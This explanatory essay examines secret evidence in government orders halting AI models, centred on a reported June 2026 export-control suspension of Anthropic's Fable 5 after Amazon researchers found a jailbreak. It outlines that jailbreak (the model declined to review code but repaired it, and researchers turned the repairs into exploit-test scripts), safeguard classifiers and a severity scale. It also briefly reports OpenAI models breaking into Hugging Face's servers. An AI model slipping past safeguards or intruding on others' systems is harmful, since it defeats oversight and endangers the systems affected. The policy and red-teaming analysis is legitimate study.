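# Secret evidence as grounds for halting an AI system

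## What secret evidence about an AI system is and why governments withhold it

Secret evidence is evidence that a government relies on against someone without showing it to them. Courts and agencies have dealt with it for decades in deportation cases, terrorist listings and reviews of foreign investment. In 2026 the problem arose with artificial intelligence. An emergency halt order stops the training, release or use of an AI system at once, before any hearing, and a government may issue one because of a document it will not let the developer read.

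In an invented case, an official at a security agency has a report that a chatbot released last week will, if a user asks in a particular way, write working code to shut down a common type of water pump. She believes the report and can have the model switched off tonight. But she cannot send the report to the company that released the chatbot, because it quotes an intercepted message, reproduces the code and names the engineer who raised the alarm. The company's staff might see at once that the testers had used an out-of-date copy of the model, or that the code fails on any pump sold since 2019, but nobody will ask them. They might also lie, since they have a product to sell, so the official cannot simply take their word. Reviewing such an order is difficult because the people best placed to find a mistake in the report cannot read it.

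### Five reasons for keeping evidence back

Intelligence sources and methods are the most familiar kind of secret. If the company learned what the intercepted message said, the sender might hear of it, work out which channel the agency was reading, and stop using it. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court accepted that a foreign intelligence service may be able to identify a source by combining a seemingly harmless fact with others it holds. An agency will therefore want to withhold dates, places and wording as well as names, but a developer would need those details to check the account against its own logs.

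Test questions need protection for a different reason. Once a model has trained on them, or its developer has tuned it to refuse exactly those questions, its results no longer show how it will handle new ones. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale had withheld the data. Scale did publish overall results for roughly 30 models, which were about 50% accurate in general, with the best at about 67%.

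A tester can release a score and keep the questions secret, but a company would find it hard to contest a score alone. The DualChem questions are deliberately ambiguous. They concern procedures that could yield a useful material or a harmful one, and the models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. A company that knew only that its model had scored 67% could not tell whether the model had helped with a weapon or only answered hard chemistry questions correctly.

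Some evidence is dangerous to read because it contains instructions for causing harm. If testers got a model to produce a synthesis route for a nerve agent or an attack on unpatched software, the transcript proving it would also show readers how to do it. Hiding the transcript from the developer would be odd, since the developer owns the system and needs to know what it produced in order to fix it. The worry is more about the other people who handle a case file, from outside lawyers to court clerks. That supports controlled viewing, but it is a poor argument for telling the developer nothing.

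A rival laboratory or a cloud provider may have supplied the evidence from its confidential records. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a US official to disclose such material without legal authority, and companies would soon stop sharing it if officials did. Yet a competitor gains when the government halts another firm's product, and a developer cannot point this out if it does not know where the accusation came from. Courts in ordinary commercial cases often address this problem by letting the other side's lawyers read trade secrets on condition that they do not share them with their client.

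The last kind is the identity of an informant, such as an employee, contractor or customer who saw something. Naming informants exposes them to retaliation and discourages others from coming forward. Even describing a tip may identify its source if, for example, it concerns a meeting that only four people attended. American courts have long protected informants' identities, within limits. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), a criminal case, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot withhold an informant's identity where it is relevant and helpful to the defence, or essential to a fair decision.

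Only some secret evidence is classified, meaning that a government has formally marked it as harmful to national security if disclosed and only people with clearance may read it. A rival's server logs or an employee's tip may be confidential but not classified. The distinction determines who else can see the evidence, but the developer that has to answer it can't see it in either case.

### Who produces it

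In the United States, the civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department that the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a June letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd raised press reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings, and asked the officials to let it publish as much of its research as possible (Budd, 2026). CAISI had stopped publishing by November, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It then had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

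A CAISI evaluation is a confidential evaluation result until CAISI publishes it, after which it is ordinary evidence that a developer can dispute in public. The amount of secret evidence therefore depends partly on publication policy, which need not be based on any of the five reasons above.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, has the larger role in secret testing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) set up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director.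 Budd takes this to mean that the director decides when to share, which would let the head of an agency that holds the evidence decide who sees it. But the sentence could also cover only the decision about which models count as advanced.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, publishes general findings but keeps details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot tune models to them. Private evaluators do much of the remaining work, but they need someone to give them access. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit group, recounts how OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and how the research groups METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had invited the two groups, and they published what they found. Evaluators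 working for a security agency may not be free to publish their findings.

### When the standard is secret too

A standard is the rule that sets what officials may do if they find that a model has a particular capability. It is separate from the evidence, and a government can keep either or both secret. The United States has a current example in the framework for reviewing AI models before release, which the administration completed at the end of July 2026.

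Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days for two tasks. Section 3(a) required the classified tests and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) required a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order calls the tests classified, but not the framework. Section 3(c) adds that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a major developer may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

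The White House did not publish the framework. An official told reporters in August that the documents being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. An early release of 132 pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement in the lawsuit, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

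On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another was a draft executive order, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model, and the office withheld them partly because customer lists are confidential. It withheld the framework partly under the Act's first exemption, which protects only properly classified records. That appears to conflict with the official's remark in August, unless the official misspoke or somebody classified the text later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by November 6.

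TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, partly agreed in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). He said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to "hide how the program works". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations from left and right have asked for the framework's text.

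Chilson's argument is stronger. Publishing a rule about who decides, within how many days and after what kind of finding reveals no source, test question or recipe. Publishing the threshold is harder to justify, because a developer that knew the exact cut-off could aim just below it. Protect Democracy asks only for the procedures, the terms and the names of those taking part, not for the thresholds or the benchmarks.

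A developer can respond to secret evidence much more easily when the rule for halting a model is public. Suppose the company in the water-pump case knows that officials may halt a model if it lets a novice disable essential services. The company can run its own trials with novices and submit the results without seeing the report. If the rule is also secret, the company has to guess both what its model did and what it would need to disprove, and a judge who reads the report in private has no published rule to apply to it.

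Nothing made public so far links the framework to halt orders. Protect Democracy alleges that officials showed it to a select group of AI companies, so the large developers may already know what it contains, while newcomers, customers and the public do not.

### Powers to stop a system

No federal statute specifically covers halting an AI model, so US officials have to use powers created for other purposes. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30 but kept all of its authority. Agencies can exclude a developer from government contracts, although a court has struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Faegre Drinker, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, September 2026). After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use sanctions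 law to freeze a foreign developer's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine providers that refuse. The main American proposals of the autumn are not law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined legislation on risk assessment, audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. He would let the government block risky training but rejects a general pause. He also wants states to be able to go beyond the federal requirements, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A leaked Anthropic bill, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten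 over $1 billion* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who could stop a release only if it risked at least $1 billion in damage or some 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The leaked bill comes from a company it would regulate, and its thresholds are high, but it would involve a judge before any halt, whereas in June the halt came first. The evidence would start with a registered evaluator who had examined the developer's models and who must report an alarming finding to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer would probably know much more about such a case than about one built on an intercepted message. Even with a judge involved, the developer might not be allowed to read all the evidence, because judges can take evidence in private.

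### What a fair procedure normally includes

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking property from people or companies without due process of law. The basic requirements of due process are notice and a hearing. Notice means telling the affected party what the government is doing and why, in enough detail for it to reply. A hearing is the chance to reply, in writing or in person, to someone who can still change the decision.

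If the party then goes to court, the judge normally reads the administrative record, the set of documents the agency had before it when it decided, and asks only whether the decision was reasonable on those documents. Judges also defer to the government, accepting its judgment unless it is clearly unsupported. This deference is strongest on national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said in substance that outsiders are poorly placed to review an expert prediction of risk.

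Secrecy weakens the developer's position at every stage, and the effects accumulate. If the notice is vague, the developer's reply will be too, and the record will contain little that counts against the agency. A judge who defers to the agency on such a one-sided record will usually find that it acted reasonably. Some countries reduce this imbalance by letting a security-cleared lawyer challenge the secret evidence in a closed hearing. In the United States, export controls are harder to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review. A developer can still argue that the government violated the Constitution, so due process matters more here than in most disputes with a regulator.

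How much process is due depends on a balance that the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits, and he argued that it owed him a hearing in person first. The Court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any further safeguard in reducing it;
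- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of that safeguard.

Invented figures can illustrate the balance. Suppose a halt costs a developer $300 million and one order in five is a mistake. If a one-page summary of the evidence would let developers expose half of those mistakes, it would prevent a wrongful halt in one order out of ten, which makes it worth about $30 million per order. The government should then provide the summary unless the staff time, delay and danger to its sources would outweigh that benefit. Courts do not do this calculation in dollars, and how much a summary would help is nearly impossible to know here. It depends on what is wrong with the evidence, and often only the developer could identify that, after reading it.

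Eldridge lost. The Court thought his interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's and that written medical reports were fairly reliable. It also noted that the agency let a claimant's representative see everything it had relied on, and sent the claimant a summary of the main evidence before ending his benefits. So in the case that American courts cite for allowing a modest procedure, the claimant's side could see the evidence. Eldridge would also have received back payments if he had won later, whereas a developer usually has no such way to recover lost sales.

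The government has two interests in a halt order, speed and secrecy, and officials tend to invoke them together. Speed can justify acting before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that immediately closed dangerous mines, partly because the owners got a prompt hearing afterwards and partly because the law set specific standards for closing a mine, which made mistakes less likely. A secret standard gives no such assurance against mistakes. Once the model is off, speed is no longer a justification, so the government must justify anything it still withholds from the developer a month later on grounds of secrecy alone.

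## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and patching software flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public, with extra safeguards to block access to the hacking capabilities both versions share. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. According to a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

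Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend and was preparing to sell shares. Officials gave their side mainly through unnamed sources, a few social media posts and one congressional hearing.

### From release to shutdown

Testers spent weeks on Fable 5 before its public release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. They were looking for jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks at once. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic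 said the company had told the government the release date several times and that nobody objected.

But security officials already had doubts about Anthropic. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) takes these details from the Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

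Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, but what they said is not public.

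Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it ninety minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan's source said there had been no earlier warning. The call came before any written order, and the deadline passed with the models still running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were off by about 10 pm.

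Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. The order also applied to the company's own foreign employees. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained that it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. Some of those people might have fixed the problem.

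### What Anthropic had to answer

In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. But Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited a danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named the outcome he feared without giving his evidence for it. Commerce had sent the letter privately, but Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Any evidence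 behind the order is still not public.

In its statement that evening, Anthropic listed what it had to go on:

- a letter without specific details of the national security concern;
- "verbal evidence" of one potential jailbreak, a narrow one;
- a report that the company believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order.

The statement does not explain how Anthropic got the report. Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, so the copy probably came from Amazon rather than the government. If a rival had supplied the tip, Anthropic might not have seen any report.

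Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believes she was the only outside expert to read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws but would repair the same code, and that the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts for testing them. She considers this ordinary defensive work. The Commerce Department, which issued the order, already had access to a qualified reader, because Moussouris sits on one of its technical advisory committees.

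Moussouris's account and Anthropic's don't quite match. On June 12 Anthropic wrote of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but Moussouris says that some of the test code was new and that the researchers had planted flaws in it. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company's first statement left out this detail, the most serious in the public record, so a reviewer who heard only from Anthropic on the first night would have missed it.

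A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic was answering an accusation about a jailbreak, while the danger Lutnick named was diversion, meaning that the models would end up with foreign military intelligence. Proof that other models can find the same flaws does not show whether a foreign service is getting access through one of Anthropic's customers. If officials were also relying on the South Korean firm, or on something the other five companies had told them, Anthropic's reply missed the point and the company could not have known it. Nothing public establishes that they were, but a developer that has to guess the case against it can rebut one piece of evidence and leave the rest unanswered.

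### The government's side

According to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, officials asked Anthropic before the letter either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (summarized in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Senior officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Arguments from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not persuade them because they felt that Amazon's findings were "proof" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government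 would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

An administration official also told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is a better argument than the one about a cyber weapon. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. On this view even a trivial jailbreak is a warning, because a second one might unlock more of those abilities. Anthropic answered that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, and that the same standard would stop all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. They had not read the Amazon report, so their signatures are evidence of how useful the models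 were to them but not of what the researchers found.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, testified to a House committee that the order was based on an official assessment of how risky it would be to let the model spread. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

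His answer is hard to reconcile with the timeline. Amazon shared its report with officials on Thursday night, and the letter went out on Friday afternoon. Either the government assessed the report very quickly, which would make a mistake more likely, or it relied on an earlier assessment that Anthropic has never described seeing, in which case the company would have spent the next two weeks rebutting only part of the case.

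### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios reporters saw (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained suspended. Lutnick wrote that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

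On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In his public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. He said officials had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the accompanying letter, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

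Lutnick did not say whether the June 12 finding had been right. The phrase "now presented" is equally consistent with a real danger that Anthropic had since removed and with one that never existed. The two sides negotiated a settlement, so nobody had to decide which it was. The settlement suited both, but it gives the next developer no precedent for what evidence is enough.

### The retest on weaker models

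The most useful evidence came out on the day the controls ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a comparator test, which runs the same task on other available models to see whether the halted model adds any danger. Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to less capable models.

Many of these models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic names its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models that Anthropic tried could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest model in Anthropic's range), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Because Kimi is made by a Chinese company, American export controls could not have kept it from a Chinese intelligence service.

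If the results are accurate, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that was more dangerous than what anyone could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the test on its own behalf, and its post omits the success rates, number of attempts and prompts. Anyone with the Amazon report and access to the eight models could fill these gaps fairly cheaply by repeating the test.

The test would have a second limit even if an outsider confirmed every result, because the researchers seem to have asked for fairly easy things. Strong and weak models will both pass a task that is easy enough for Haiku, so the result doesn't show which is stronger. Officials feared that the same technique, aimed at harder targets, would release abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post does not describe an attempt to push it further.

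Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Her first prediction seems to have been wrong and her second at least partly right.

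When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 routes it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model and one of those that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer. This makes sense if the answer was harmless all along and officials wanted to see the safeguard work, but much less sense if the answer itself was the threat.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and its post does not say when CAISI ran the tests or what it measured. If the summary is accurate, it seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony. He named CAISI as the place where the department assesses such risks, yet CAISI's researchers praised the safeguards that were in place when the department acted. They may have tested the old safeguards only after June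 12, or the department may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model. CAISI could clear this up by publishing a dated summary of its results.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about words. Sacks talked about a cyber weapon and Anthropic about a minor finding, and no agreed measure existed for comparing the two descriptions. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers add up four ratings:

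- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, which scorers may raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

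Anthropic's own tests found no capability gain from the Amazon finding, so on those results it would be rated CJS-0. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which wrote the first draft, although Amazon is one of its partners. The scale also has the same weakness as the retest, because a researcher who tries only easy targets will record no gain. It could still help when evidence is secret. An official who can't reveal a technique might be able to reveal its four ratings, and the developer would then at least know whether to dispute what the jailbreak produces or how hard it is to use.

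### How a letter to one company works

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter. Kessler called it that in Congress, and lawyers who have analysed it agree. The procedure has four steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed regulations.
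2. Normally BIS publishes a rule that applies to every exporter. With an "is informed" letter it instead notifies one company, in private, that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, with no period for public comment.
3. BIS needs a legal ground. Lutnick cited two, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation covering an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security.
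4. The company can apply for a licence. Until it has one, it risks penalties for every transaction that the letter covers.

BIS has used "is informed" letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. The letters are therefore quick to issue partly because fewer people check them.

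The letter applied to users and staff inside the United States through the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. But chatbot users receive only text, not the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). BIS advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access. Rozenshtein nevertheless calls the legal framework plausible on its face, because a model's answers might count as technology if they help someone develop a controlled item such as a hacking tool. The Harvard Law Review essay is more doubtful, and notes that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers. Mayer Brown accepts that public information gave some basis for the fear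 of foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide ban on that ground unprecedented.

A court would have had little chance to examine the evidence. Under section 1762 of the Act, most of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply, including the part that lets a judge set aside an arbitrary decision. A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the government exceeded the powers Congress granted. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court left both arguments open under an older export law with a similar exemption.

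Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 over whether chatbot access counts as an export, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left Legion little to ask for. Even a full trial might not have examined the Amazon report, because whether chatbot access is an export doesn't depend on how bad the jailbreak was. A ruling on that question wouldn't have shown whether the order was well founded. A claim that Anthropic had been denied due process would have come closer to the evidence, since the main issue would have been the company's lack of notice.

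### What a reviewer needed on June 12

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked twelve questions covering much of the missing information. They asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding and for the technical evaluations. They also asked who prepared the evaluations, whether other models had the same capability, when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, and what would get the order lifted. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary. A reviewer on the first evening would have needed nearly the same information, and could have shown Anthropic most of it.

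| What the reviewer needed | Who had it | Could Anthropic safely see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Amazon report, with prompts, outputs and model versions | Amazon and the government; Anthropic had a report it believed was the same | Yes |
| The same tasks run on other models | Anthropic, in a first version | Yes |
| The same technique tried on harder targets | Possibly nobody | Yes |
| What the other five companies said | The government | The substance, perhaps without names |
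| Any intelligence about diversion | The government, if it existed | Probably only a summary |
| A dated record of calls and requests | Both sides | Yes |
| The conditions for lifting the order | The government | Yes |

The Amazon report was the easiest case. Anthropic owned the model and already knew about the technique, so officials could have confirmed that they meant this report without revealing anything. One sentence would have told Anthropic whether it was answering the right accusation. Publishing the report, however, could have let other people copy the technique before Anthropic had blocked it.

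The test in the third row would have taken longest and was the most important to the government's argument. A tester would choose hard tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, then try them on Fable 5 using Amazon's technique. If Fable 5 failed them all, the jailbreak was probably as narrow as Anthropic said. If it succeeded, the comparison with Haiku was irrelevant. This might have taken a few days, which could have justified a short halt with a fixed end date but not one that ran "until further notice".

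Intelligence about diversion is the only item on the list with a strong claim to secrecy, but officials could still have told Anthropic which customer worried them without explaining how they knew. They seem to have done this a few weeks earlier. According to a source close to the company, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so.

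## Weighing secret evidence before issuing an order

In June the Commerce Department had Amazon's report for less than a day before it restricted Anthropic's models. An official with that little time can't repeat the experiments or question the sources herself. She can still find out where the evidence came from and what might be wrong with it, and estimate how likely the danger is. US intelligence agencies have written rules for part of this job, but the rules don't cover test results from companies or civilian laboratories, so the official has to know what to ask about those results.

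### Grading an intelligence report

The rules come from two directives by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers how analysts should reason and express doubt. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how they should describe their sources. Congress demanded better practice in a 2004 law, partly because of a flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University.

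Analysts describe a source's quality in a short note called a source descriptor. It can cover whether the source saw the events directly, what expertise and motives the source has, how old the information is, whether anyone has validated it, and whether an adversary might have planted it. In the water-pump case, the official should be able to learn from the descriptor whether the sender of the intercepted message ran the code or only heard about it, and whether he was trying to sell it, since a seller has a reason to exaggerate. If her copy of the report has no descriptors, she should ask for them. Even copies that an agency has edited for readers with lower clearance should normally keep some sourcing information.

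ODNI also encourages analysts to summarize their sources as a whole, noting which matter most and which confirm or contradict each other. Two reports confirm each other only if one could have been wrong without the other. An agency report, a rival company's tip and a news story may all come from one transcript, in which case the official has only one piece of evidence. The calls that other companies made to officials in June were strong confirmation if each company had tested Fable 5 and found a problem, but they added very little if the companies had heard about Amazon's finding and were worried by it. An intelligence analyst who cites a phone conversation must normally keep a record of it for at least a year, and it would be sensible for any official considering a halt order to do the same.

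The standards also require analysts to separate what their sources reported from what they assume or conclude. "A customer with ties to a foreign army has an account" might be a reported fact, while "the army is using the account" is an assumption without evidence of use. Analysts should consider other explanations and mention significant evidence against their view. For the pump message, the sender might have been boasting, or the code might have come from a different model. An official who finds no alternatives in a report should ask the analyst to name the best one and say what evidence would support it.

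Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. ODNI gives analysts fixed terms for it:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is a judgment about how good the basis for the estimate is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst with one untested informant might call it likely that the chatbot can disable pumps, but have low confidence in that judgment. An analyst whose team tried the code on forty pumps and saw it fail on nearly all of them might call a successful attack very unlikely and have high confidence. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

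The official needs to know both how likely the harm is and how confident the analysts are in that estimate. The likelihood and severity of the harm affect whether she should halt the model at all, while confidence has more to do with timing. When confidence is low, one more fact could change the estimate a lot, so waiting a few hours for it may be very valuable. Waiting is less useful when analysts have already checked everything they can.

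These directives bind the intelligence agencies. They do not cover the Commerce Department's testing centre or companies that submit tips, so a halt order can depend on evidence that no analyst has graded. The intelligence agencies can also send out urgent reports without full sourcing, but they must reissue them with sources as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. Under a similar rule, a halt order based on such a report could expire after 30 days unless the sourced version has arrived and still supports the order.

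### Questions to ask about a test result

A confidential evaluation result usually reaches a senior official as one sentence, such as "the model can write working exploits". The sentence may be true and still give her no reason to halt the product on sale. These six questions would help her find out:

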